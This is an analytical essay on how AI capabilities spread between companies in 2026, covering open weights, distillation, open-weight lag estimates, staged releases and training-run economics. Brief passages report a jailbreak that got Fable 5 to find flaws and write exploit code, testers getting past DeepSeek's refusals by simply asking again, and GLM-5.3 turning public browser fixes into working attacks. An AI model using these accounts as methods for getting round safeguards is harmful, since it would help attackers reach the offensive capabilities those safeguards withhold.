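Even an organization that can afford the chips may save money by buying answers from someone else. On 16 Nvidia GB300 chips, vLLM produced up to 370 tokens a second for a single user. At the same $4.30 an hour per chip, that is about $52 per million tokens even if the user keeps the chips busy all day, while Moonshot charges $15. A hosting company can serve many people on the same chips at once and split the hourly cost among them. Much of a small operator's running cost is effectively fixed, so c is low only for providers with many customers.

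Better software can reduce this cost without new chips. vLLM reached 370 tokens a second by having a small model draft several tokens at a time for Kimi K3 to check all at once. Without that technique, it ran at 118 tokens a second, which implies a cost of about $160 per million tokens.

Moonshot also ran short of chips. Within days of launching Kimi K3, it paused new subscriptions because requests had nearly reached the limit of its computing clusters, Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 20)* (2026) reported. The company had the weights and the expertise but couldn't serve everyone who wanted to pay.

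Releasing the weights let other companies serve some of those customers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, described this as unlocking computing capacity that others had built. The benefit is smaller if that capacity is already running other models.

Moonshot also kept some legal control over Kimi K3. Companies that sell access to AI models and have annual revenue of more than $20 million need a separate agreement before using it commercially, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. The restriction applies to many of the companies best equipped to run the model, so its weights are still partly excludable even though anyone can download them.

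### How capabilities pass between companies

A company can gain a capability from another one in several ways, and they differ in what the recipient ends up with.

| Channel | What the recipient gets | Can the source reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Paid access | Answers | Yes, by refusing further requests |
| Open weights | A model to run and modify | No |
| Published methods | Instructions, but no trained model | No |
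| Distillation | Some of another model's skills | Only by preventing further collection of answers |
| Staff moving between firms | Experience, including of what failed | No |

Paid access avoids a problem Arrow identified with selling information. Buyers can't tell what information is worth until they have seen it, and then they no longer need to pay. AI customers can try a model on a few questions without getting the means to answer the rest. The seller also controls future use. Moonshot, for example, paused new subscriptions but continued to serve existing customers.

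A recipient of open weights can adapt the model as well as run it. The coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). But having the weights doesn't necessarily enable the recipient to train a successor. Moonshot didn't release all of Kimi K3's training data or every part of the training process, as Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* notes. Even if a developer keeps its next model private, it can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

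Published methods can improve many models rather than reproducing one. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses a version of Nvidia's LatentMoE design, which compresses the data going to the experts so a model can have more of them at a similar running cost. Moonshot in turn published FlashKDA, fast code for part of the model's attention mechanism, which relates each token to earlier ones. The vLLM team adopted it, and Shikhar Mishra, an independent contributor, made it faster on H100 chips. Within a day, the team had tested Mishra's improvements on newer chips and added them to vLLM.

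Arrow also mentioned that information can spread when people change jobs. Romer's distinction between skills and designs applies when a researcher moves to a competitor. Both companies can use the ideas the researcher developed, but only the new employer has the researcher's time and judgment. A contract may delay the move or prohibit the use of certain documents, but it can't erase what the researcher has learned.

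People who steal weights or secret methods can also go on using their copies, whatever the owner does afterward.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a student model learns from the answers of a teacher model. The student's developer sends the teacher many questions, discards the answers that fail some check, and trains the student to produce the rest. At Kimi K3's output price, a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $30,000. That doesn't include training the student, but it is far less than it would cost to develop a model that can write such answers.

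A developer that has the teacher's weights can also copy its probabilities. For each position in a text, training then tries to minimize:

loss = −Σ pᵢ × ln qᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the teacher gives to token i, qᵢ is the student's probability for the same token, and the sum covers every possible token. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match.

An encyclopedia gives a student model only the correct continuation of "The capital of Australia is". A teacher model might give 90% to Canberra, 8% to Sydney and almost nothing to unrelated words, so the student also learns which wrong answers are plausible. Paid services usually return text with few or no probabilities, so students of closed models mostly learn from the text alone.

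The text can still be very useful because a worked solution to a math problem shows steps that a model might otherwise need thousands of attempts to discover through reinforcement learning. But the student learns only the skills that the questions bring out, and it may copy the teacher's mistakes. It also needs enough pretraining to use the answers.

Thinking Machines, an American startup, used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune. Anthropic and US officials have accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and Moonshot hadn't responded publicly when Digital Trends reported on the weights' release. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) notes that Kimi K3 did much worse at cybersecurity and mathematics than its scores on popular benchmarks suggest, which could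 be a sign of distillation. This is weak evidence, because the pattern could also appear if a developer focused its own training on popular tasks.

A developer can make distillation harder by closing suspicious accounts or hiding its model's reasoning. Neither affects a student that has already finished training.

### Hybrid corn and the S-shaped curve

Economists and marketing researchers have long studied how physical products spread. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, examined why some parts of the United States adopted hybrid seed, a cross between different strains of corn, much sooner than others. He fitted a logistic curve to the share of corn land planted with it in each area:

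share = K / (1 + e^(−(a + b × t)))

K is the ceiling at which adoption levels off, b sets the speed of adoption, a shifts the curve earlier or later, and t is time in years. Adoption starts slowly, speeds up until about the midpoint, then slows again. With b = 1, it takes four years to go from 12% to 88% of the ceiling, and with b = 0.5 it takes eight.

In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), Griliches distinguished the availability of good seed from farmers' willingness to use it. Hybrids covered 10% of the corn land in parts of Iowa by 1936 but did not reach that share in parts of Alabama until after 1948. Breeders had to develop different hybrids for different growing conditions, and seed companies started where they expected the most profit.

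Once hybrid seed was available, farmers switched faster where they had more to gain. Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20% more everywhere, so they added more bushels on land that was already productive. In western Nebraska, where yields were low and unreliable, adoption leveled off at about 30 to 60% because hybrids weren't profitable on poorer land.

Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, based a model on the idea that people are more likely to buy a product for the first time when more people already have it. If A is the share of eventual buyers who have bought it so far, then:

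dA/dt = (p + q × A) × (1 − A)

The factor 1 − A is the share who haven't bought yet. The coefficient p describes people who buy regardless of what others do, and q describes the influence of earlier buyers. Suppose p is 0.03 and q is 0.38 a year. About 4% of eventual buyers have the product after one year, 33% after five and 81% after ten. Sales peak after:

ln(q/p) / (p + q) ≈ 6.2 years

Bass tested the model on historical data for eleven consumer durables and found that it predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well. *Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model*, a textbook chapter, gives VCRs and answering machines as further examples of good forecasts. A later version of the model, described in the teaching note *The Bass Model*, allows marketing to speed up adoption.

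These curves may describe how many people start using AI, but they fit the supply of AI less well. Anyone with the hardware could obtain the Kimi K3 weights on the day Moonshot released them, without waiting for a version adapted to their region. vLLM and AMD published instructions for running the model the same day. The number of companies able to offer a model can therefore jump when its weights are released, instead of rising gradually.

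The basic Bass model also assumes that anyone who wants the product can buy it. If a forecaster fitted it to Kimi subscriptions in July 2026, the pause caused by a lack of chips would look like a loss of interest. For corn, Griliches found that seed supply was rarely the limiting factor after the first few years.

The number of first-time buyers is also a poor measure of how much AI people use. A household that buys a VCR rarely needs many more, but a programmer who starts by asking a model a few questions may later run agents that use millions of tokens a day. AI models also improve and get cheaper while people are still adopting them. Griliches similarly noted that better corn hybrids could raise the ceiling on adoption, but the quality of AI changes much faster.

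### Why use can lag behind supply

A company that wants to use a newly released model first needs people who can set it up, or a provider to do it for them. Running Kimi K3 on its release day required a specially packaged version of vLLM, because the model depended on software not yet in general release.

Then the company has to connect the model to its existing systems. Moonshot warns that Kimi K3's output can become very unstable if the surrounding software doesn't pass all of its earlier reasoning back to it, or if a user switches to it from another model mid-session. It may also make unexpected decisions when instructions are ambiguous, so companies may need to rewrite instructions that worked well with a different model. Like breeding corn for local conditions, this work has to be repeated in many places even though the basic invention is available to everyone.

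Trust can take even longer to build. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that organizations should be cautious about models whose origins they can't fully examine. An open-weight release may not reveal the model's training data.

Companies can limit the risk by starting with less important work. Fortune reports that the delivery company DoorDash assigned Kimi K2.6 what its technology chief called "lower-level work". Similarly, almost none of Iowa's farmers planted hybrid corn on all their corn land the first time they tried it.

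## How long after a capability first exists can others use it?

The release of Claude Fable 5 is a rough guide. Selected organizations were using an Anthropic model of similar ability by April 7, 2026. The public could buy Fable 5 two months later, in June, and an open-weight model passed its overall score about five months after that. Developers and governments largely decide how long the public waits for a new model, while the wait for an open-weight equivalent depends more on how fast other developers catch up.

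### From the developer to the public

Companies rarely say when they finish training a model, so outsiders usually can't tell how long it stayed private. Claude Mythos Preview is a partial exception, because Anthropic announced it without making it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic feared that attackers would misuse the model, so it gave access to about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software, to let them fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Many of them had been using it for several weeks when Anthropic announced it on April 7.

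Scarce computing capacity may also have been a reason for the limited release. Anthropic was short of compute that spring, and it planned to charge participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once the free credits ran out. But in its announcement, Anthropic gave misuse as the reason and made a wider release conditional on better safeguards, not on more computing capacity.

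On June 2, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later, it judged that its safeguards were strong enough and launched Fable 5 to the public at $10 and $50 per million tokens, less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

The safeguards rely on classifiers, separate AI systems that screen users' requests. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt at distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In Anthropic's tests, which didn't include attempts to evade the safeguards, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive hacking tasks. Only approved organizations got Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cybersecurity safeguards. So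 on June 9 the public got the model's programming and research skills but not its hacking skills.

Limited computing power restricted how much access to Fable 5 Anthropic could sell. The company included the model in its subscriptions only until June 22, after which subscribers would have to pay separately to use it until Anthropic had enough capacity.

### The June withdrawal and the first release of GPT-5.6

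Fable 5 was on sale for three days. On June 12, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from providing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national, as Fortune (2026) reported. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it shut off both models for all customers.

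The government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. When it later tested this, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration.

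If Anthropic's account is right, the order took a whole model off the market to withhold something that other sellers already supplied. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government didn't give details of its concern in its letter.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until July 7, then had to pay extra. Mythos 5 returned only to a set of American organizations at first.

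OpenAI had a new model ready and wanted to release it broadly, but the government asked it to start with a small group, according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). About 20 partners had access from June 26 while federal officials tested the model. Quartz (2026) reported that the general release began on July 9, after the administration approved it. OpenAI also offered an especially fast version on Cerebras chips, at first only to selected customers because it was still adding capacity.

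| Dates in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | What held supply back |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 to June 9 | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organizations, later about 200 | Expected misuse |
| June 9 to June 12 | Claude Fable 5 | The public, without its hacking skills | Expected misuse, plus scarce capacity for subscribers |
| June 12 to July 1 | Claude Fable 5 | No customers | Government order |
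| June 26 to July 9 | GPT-5.6 | About 20 partners | Government request |

Expected misuse caused the longest wait, 63 days, compared with 19 days for the withdrawal and 13 for the limited release of GPT-5.6. Scarce capacity didn't clearly delay any of these launches, but it affected how much customers could use and what they paid.

Both companies objected to how the government had acted. OpenAI didn't want this kind of approval to become the normal process. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Restrictions on access to hacking skills lasted much longer than the disputes. In October, Anthropic was still asking security professionals to apply for access, which it had divided into three tiers.

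### How to calculate an open-weight lag

The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on an index from Artificial Analysis. The calculation for any given day is:

lag = that day − first day a public closed model scored at least as high as the best open-weight model

Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI released on November 4, 2026, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach that level, had done so 64 days earlier. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

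The lag is therefore shortest on the day of each release. If a new open-weight model appeared every 90 days and always matched a closed model that was 64 days old, the lag would rise from 64 to 154 days between releases and average 109. Raschka's figures for earlier releases, including 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, are all lags on the day the weights came out.

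A lag in days also doesn't depend on the size of the leader's latest improvement. On December 3, the best closed model was Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 368. If it had scored 338, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still have been 93 days behind, but customers would have had much less reason to pay for the closed model.

Kimi K3.1 Pro also scored higher than the original Fable 5, which had launched 148 days before the Kimi weights came out. The delay was 211 days if we count from April 7, when Mythos Preview was already in use, and assume that the preview would have scored about as well as Fable 5. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to the preview or somewhat stronger, so the true figure might be slightly lower. It could also be higher, because the preview existed for some unknown time before April 7. Raschka's method, like most published lag estimates, leaves out private models.

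### The effect of the matching rule

Epoch AI used its Capabilities Index to calculate the lag for every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and found an average of four months. That was slightly longer than the three months it had found for January 2023 to October 2025.

The index has a margin of error, so Epoch AI had to decide when to count an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed one. It repeatedly drew random samples from its benchmark results and recalculated the index for each one. If the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of these samples, it counted as having caught up. This rule is generous because a model that is probably worse can still pass. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have a higher estimated score than the closed model, the average lag rose from four months to six.

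Raschka's rule is closer to the stricter version, so the six-month figure is the better comparison for the 93 days. The gap in scores also suggests that four months is an underestimate. Open-weight models trailed by an average of 8 points, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

### Lags in cybersecurity

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking skills with a set of 70 short tasks and with cyber ranges. The tasks call for particular skills, such as finding a flaw in a program. Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack by itself.

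On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model five months older. In a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network with about 20 hosts, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI thought the full attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

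AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* combines these results into a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The four- and seven-month figures come from different kinds of test, so the spread between them isn't a margin of error. AISI put less weight on the seven-month figure because it used fewer cyber ranges than short tasks. It also couldn't tell whether models got stuck because they lacked a hacking skill or because they couldn't keep a long plan going.

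GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through the 32-step task, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 nearly finished it, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A model can evidently trail the leaders by only months in release date and still fail to complete most of a task that they nearly finish. AISI warned that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the big jump in hacking ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April.

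Later tests suggest that this jump did set open-weight models back. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. That is at the upper end of AISI's range, but Epoch AI used its own index, so the difference doesn't prove that the lag grew.

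### Mozilla's estimate and the cost of running the model yourself

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, measured the lag using METR's time horizons. In its September 2026 analysis, open-weight models reached a given horizon about 4.4 months after closed ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the analysis as partly advocacy, but the estimate is close to what Epoch AI got with its more generous rule.

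These comparisons mostly use open-weight models running on a hosting company's servers. Few people who download the best weights can run them, as the hardware needs of Kimi K3 showed. In Mozilla's report, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the best closed one on the general index. The best model that fit on a single server was 10 points below the top, and the best that fit on one GPU (the kind of chip that runs most AI models) was 23 points below.

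The newest estimate of the lag in months for consumer graphics cards is from August 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) puts it at a year or less on several measures, including science questions and a public vote on which model gives better answers. The leading open-weight models have since become far too large for such a card, so the estimate may not fit 2026 well. But small models have also improved, and Mozilla's 23 points can't be converted directly into months.

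| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on a general index, December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo on the same index and date | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General index, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 with a stricter match |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks, data to September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, models from the first half of 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
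| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Models on one consumer graphics card, 2025 | Up to a year |

Some skills spread more slowly than a general index suggests. For example, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months in a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly. Epoch AI also notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which suggests its estimate of the lag is too short.

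The published scores also come from models tested under good conditions. AISI allowed five attempts at each short task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and leaderboards often list a model at its highest reasoning setting. Someone who pays for one quick attempt could see a larger or smaller gap. AISI thought it had slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it didn't tune its setup to maximize their performance.

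### Does each benchmark belong to an era?

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, objects to drawing one continuous trend through all these scores. It argues that people design a benchmark to tell apart the models of their time and lose interest in it once most good models score near the top. A comparison on an old benchmark can therefore show open-weight models catching up on something that no longer matters much.

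One analysis divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning, and agents that carry out long tasks) and compares models in each era on benchmarks that mattered at the time. A leading developer moves ahead at the start of an era, and others work out its methods, with help from distillation, until they catch up. In each era, open-weight models caught up with the first closed model in about half the time it took in the era before.

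Three eras are very few for a trend, and choosing their start dates and the models and tests that represent them takes judgment. But the cycle would explain why an average lag changes with the months it covers, and it is a good reason not to extend a short trend very far. Mozilla found that the time horizon of open-weight models doubled every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, the gap would close in roughly a year. But open-weight models may be improving quickly because they are copying the latest breakthrough, in which case the next one would put closed models ahead again.

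An earlier extrapolation has already failed. Around mid-2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026), a half-joking company blog post, fitted a line to the lag on Artificial Analysis's main index and projected that it would reach zero around December 3, 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a different Artificial Analysis index.

### What a short lag does to prices

Epoch AI concluded from its finding about consumer graphics cards that a short lag leaves a developer little time to charge a premium for a new capability. It expected companies to keep improving their models or compete on other services. According to Cloutier and colleagues, investors had a similar concern about Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, that AI models might become a commodity with thin profit margins if cheap models are good enough.

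Closed competitors can put pressure on prices even sooner. GPT-5.6 Sol went on general sale a month after Fable 5's launch, at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, about half what Anthropic charged for Fable 5.

Most of the money still goes to closed models. They received 96% of revenue on OpenRouter from May to September 2025, according to a Linux Foundation finding that Tom's Hardware cites. Mozilla reported in July 2026 that open models accounted for about a third of AI use but 4% of the revenue.

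Low prices account for most of the difference between those two shares. Suppose open-weight models supply one third of all tokens at a tenth of the closed price, in line with the discount of about 90% that Demirer and colleagues found. Their share of revenue is then:

(1/3 × 0.1) / (1/3 × 0.1 + 2/3 × 1) ≈ 5%

So the 4% figure doesn't mean that hardly anyone uses open models, which supplied a third of customers' tokens. It is still unclear why customers bought the other two thirds at ten times the price.

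How soon others can use a capability depends partly on practical constraints. *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports Mozilla's finding that businesses prefer closed systems because open ones are harder to deploy, support and govern. Mozilla's technology chief said companies choose closed models for particular jobs rather than for everything they do.

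Closed developers also keep releasing newer models. Fable 5 came out in June, Fable 5.1 had followed by the start of September, and Fable 5.2 led the index by December. During those months, no open-weight model matched the best closed model available at the time. The short lag mainly limits what Anthropic can charge for older capabilities. The company can still charge a premium for the newest ones as long as customers value the improvement.

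But the revenue figures may be out of date, because the OpenRouter data end in September 2025, before the strongest open-weight models appeared. By August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter had open weights. Cloutier and colleagues say that almost nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. If they are right, a lag of similar length threatens the prices of closed models more in 2026 than it did in early 2025.

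### How much time defenders get

AISI treats the lag as time to prepare. While only closed models have a dangerous skill, their developers can watch for misuse, close accounts and give defenders special access. Nobody can do these things once the weights are public, and users can remove any safeguards trained into the model. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

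Organizations in Project Glasswing could start preparing before any public release. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Everyone else has had less time to prepare, because Fable 5's safeguards blocked defenders from much of the same work as attackers.

Cost matters as well as access. At list prices, a full-length run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

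Finding flaws early only helps if the fixes reach users. The first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and Anthropic said that checking, reporting and repairing them had become the bottleneck. Delays in getting fixes to users can help attackers. In October, Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that were public but hadn't yet gone out in an update, and the model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

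## When does expected progress make developers wait, and when does it make them hurry?

A developer that expects better methods or chips has a reason to put off big commitments, such as starting a training run. Once it has a finished model, the same expectation gives it a reason to sell quickly, because other companies' next models will reduce what customers will pay. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new leading model about every two months in 2026. Waiting is harder to observe, since companies rarely announce training runs they have postponed.

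### A stock that loses value in storage

A finished model usually falls in price while its developer waits to release it, unlike gasoline held back for summer. Storing the weights costs almost nothing, but at Epoch AI's average rate of price decline, customers could get the same performance for about half as much after three months.

A trained model loses value because other models become better or cheaper, even though its weights don't wear out. Economists call this obsolescence. A developer may still hold a model back to prevent misuse, to satisfy a government or because it has too few chips to serve the model, but it can't expect a better price later.

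### Why buyers of new technology wait

In *On technological expectations* (1983), first published in 1976, the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued that expected improvements strongly influence when firms adopt a new technology. It makes sense for a firm that has yet to invest to turn down a profitable machine if it expects a better one soon. A government program to speed up innovation may therefore slow adoption for a while.

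The basic oxygen furnace, a breakthrough in steelmaking, dates from 1949. The first major American producer waited until 1964 to adopt it, according to *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002), a survey of research on such delays. The furnace accounted for 12% of US steel capacity in 1968 and 80% in 1980. Steelmakers may have been waiting for the technology to mature.

*The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption* (Weiss, 1994) found support for Rosenberg's argument among makers of printed circuit boards who were deciding whether to adopt a new way of mounting components. Uncertainty about how the technology would progress discouraged them from adopting the version already on sale.

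The benefit of keeping a decision open is called an option value. Suppose a training run costs $100 million and a model trained today would earn $120 million, for a profit of $20 million. In six months, the developer will know whether a promising new method works. If it does, a model trained then would earn $200 million. If it doesn't, the model would earn only $60 million, because rivals will have moved ahead, so the developer would cancel the run. With even odds, the expected profit from waiting is:

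0.5 × $100 million + 0.5 × $0 = $50 million

Training today would be profitable, but waiting six months is better. If the developer had to train then regardless, its expected profit would be only $30 million, so the right to cancel is worth $20 million.

The option to wait is more valuable when a decision is hard to reverse. Hoppe describes a model in which a firm can adopt a technology only once and therefore demands more from it than an ordinary profit calculation would. A company that pays for AI by the token loses little by starting now because it can switch next month, whereas a developer can't recover what it has spent on training.

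### The longest worthwhile training run

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out how this affects the length of training. Suppose a developer wants a finished model by a fixed date, and chooses its chips and methods on the day training starts. A longer run gives the chips more time to work, but it has to start earlier, with worse technology. If technology improves at a continuous rate g, a run of T years produces:

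effective compute = k × T × e^(−gT)

Here k is the effective compute that the budget would provide per year with the technology available on the finish date. The derivative is k × e^(−gT) × (1 − gT), which is positive for short runs, negative for long ones and zero at:

T = 1/g

If chips and methods together improve 3-fold a year, g is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and the best length is 0.91 years, or about 11 months. At 10-fold a year, the best length is about 5 months. The table shows the effective compute from other lengths as a share of the maximum.

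| Length of run | Technology improves 3-fold a year | Technology improves 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 57% | 88% |
| 6 months | 86% | 99% |
| 12 months | Over 99% | 63% |
| 24 months | 66% | 13% |

A run half as long as the best one still produces 82% of the maximum, so a developer with other reasons to prefer a shorter run loses little by choosing one.

Sevilla and colleagues got very different limits on the length of a training run depending on what they expected to improve. With better chips alone, the limit was 3.6 years. Adding better algorithms reduced it to 1.2 years, and adding growth in the developer's budget reduced it to 6.5 months. Their estimate of algorithmic progress came from image recognition, and they thought it was probably too slow for language models. In 2025, Epoch AI updated the calculation with 3-fold progress in algorithms and 1.35-fold progress in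 chips, and got 8.6 months (confidence interval 6.1 to 14.2).

Sevilla and colleagues say their argument still applies even though developers can usually move their deadlines. Many developers start runs at different times, they reason, so whichever one releases the model trained with the most compute in a given quarter will probably have used close to the best length for a run.

The same formula applies without a deadline if a developer cares about its position relative to the frontier. Suppose it starts today with fixed technology, while the frontier's effective compute grows at rate g. The developer's total effective compute grows in proportion to T, so its total relative to the frontier is again proportional to T × e^(−gT). But g must now also include growth in rivals' budgets. If physical compute grows 5-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold, the frontier's effective compute grows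 15-fold a year and the best length is 4.4 months.

### Upgrades during training

A developer has less reason to wait if it can improve a run after starting it. It can save the weights, stop the run, and resume on newer chips. If it could also adopt every new method immediately and at no cost, a run of T years would produce:

effective compute = k × (1 − e^(−gT)) / g

Effective compute always increases with the length of the run, T, so no run is too long and the developer might as well start now. But starting very early wouldn't help much. At 3-fold annual progress, the last 11 months would contribute 63% of the effective compute of an endless run.

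During a training run, a developer can add chips or alter the training data, but it can't easily change the network's design. In one scenario, Sevilla and colleagues let the developer buy more and better chips as its budget grows but keep its original algorithms. The best length for the run is then 10.2 months, compared with 6.5 months if the developer can't add chips.

Developers also keep training finished models, for example with reinforcement learning, and release the results as new versions. They can add a new method to the next version without losing all the earlier work, so starting the first run early is less risky than the formula suggests.

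Renting chips has the opposite effect. A developer that needs only a small share of the chips available for rent can wait until shortly before its deadline, then train briefly on a large number of them. This strategy assumes rents will fall, but many rose in 2026.

### How long training runs have been

Epoch AI found that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 among 38 language models that were in the top five by compute at release. On that trend, runs would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If the central estimate is right, a typical frontier run in mid-2025 took about four and a half months.

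That is roughly half the limit, and close to the 4.4 months calculated above for a developer that wants to do well against a moving frontier. The match could be a coincidence. Developers might also have kept runs short because equipment fails, or because they lose sales while a model is training. Sevilla and colleagues mention that Meta could train its OPT model on 128 machines for only a day or two at a time before a failure that people had to fix.

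Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. If developers stop lengthening them, compute will grow more slowly unless they add chips faster.

### The cost of arriving late

The training formula doesn't include what a developer earns. Suppose a model brings in revenue at a yearly rate R when it launches, the price of its capability falls 13-fold a year, and the number of tokens it sells stays constant. Over its lifetime it earns:

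R / ln 13 ≈ 0.39 × R

The model's lifetime revenue equals 4.7 months of revenue at the opening rate, even if the model stays on sale forever. If the developer launches three months late, lifetime revenue will be 47% lower, because the price will have fallen by that much.

If the market's volume grows v-fold a year, lifetime revenue is R / ln(13/v), as long as v is less than 13. The table gives this in months of revenue at the opening rate.

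| Yearly growth in volume | If the model stays on sale forever | If the developer retires it after a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 months | 4.3 months |
| 5-fold | 12.6 months | 7.7 months |
| 10-fold | 46 months | 10.6 months |
| 13-fold | No limit | 12 months |

With 10-fold growth, launching three months late costs a developer only about 6% of lifetime revenue if it can still win the same share of the market.

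Anthropic's overall business grew much faster than that in early 2026, but customers tend to move to newer models, so the volume of any one model may grow slowly or shrink. The fixed 13-fold decline is also a simplification. Developers often keep an old model's list price unchanged and lose customers instead, which has a similar effect on revenue.

GPT-5, which OpenAI replaced after four months, illustrates the problem. In their study of the company's finances, Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI barely broke even in that period after paying for salaries and marketing, before counting research. It probably made a loss after giving Microsoft its share of revenue. They still don't conclude that GPT-5 was a bad investment.

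Launching a model can bring benefits that outlast it. Customers who build software around the model may buy its successor, and their use provides data for training. A leading model may also attract researchers, though this effect is hard to measure.

A developer can also use a new model in its own research. If the model makes research 10% faster, having it three months earlier saves about nine days of work on the next model. This is a reason to finish training early, but not necessarily to release the model early, because the developer's researchers can use it before the public does.

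### Pre-emption

Competition can make companies launch earlier than would be best for any of them. In the standard explanation, which Hoppe traces to Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), two firms each want to be first with a technology that gets cheaper or better over time.

Suppose two developers could each launch a model in month 12. The first to launch would earn $300 million and the other $200 million. Launching earlier means selling a less polished model, which costs the first to launch $20 million for every month before month 12. If one developer plans to launch in month 12, the other can launch in month 11 and earn $280 million instead of $200 million. The developer that planned on month 12 then prefers month 10, and so on. They stop at month 7, when launching early has cost the whole $100 million advantage of being first, and both developers earn $200 million.

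This wouldn't happen if the developers could make binding promises about their launch dates. Uncertainty about a rival's abilities also tends to slow the race.

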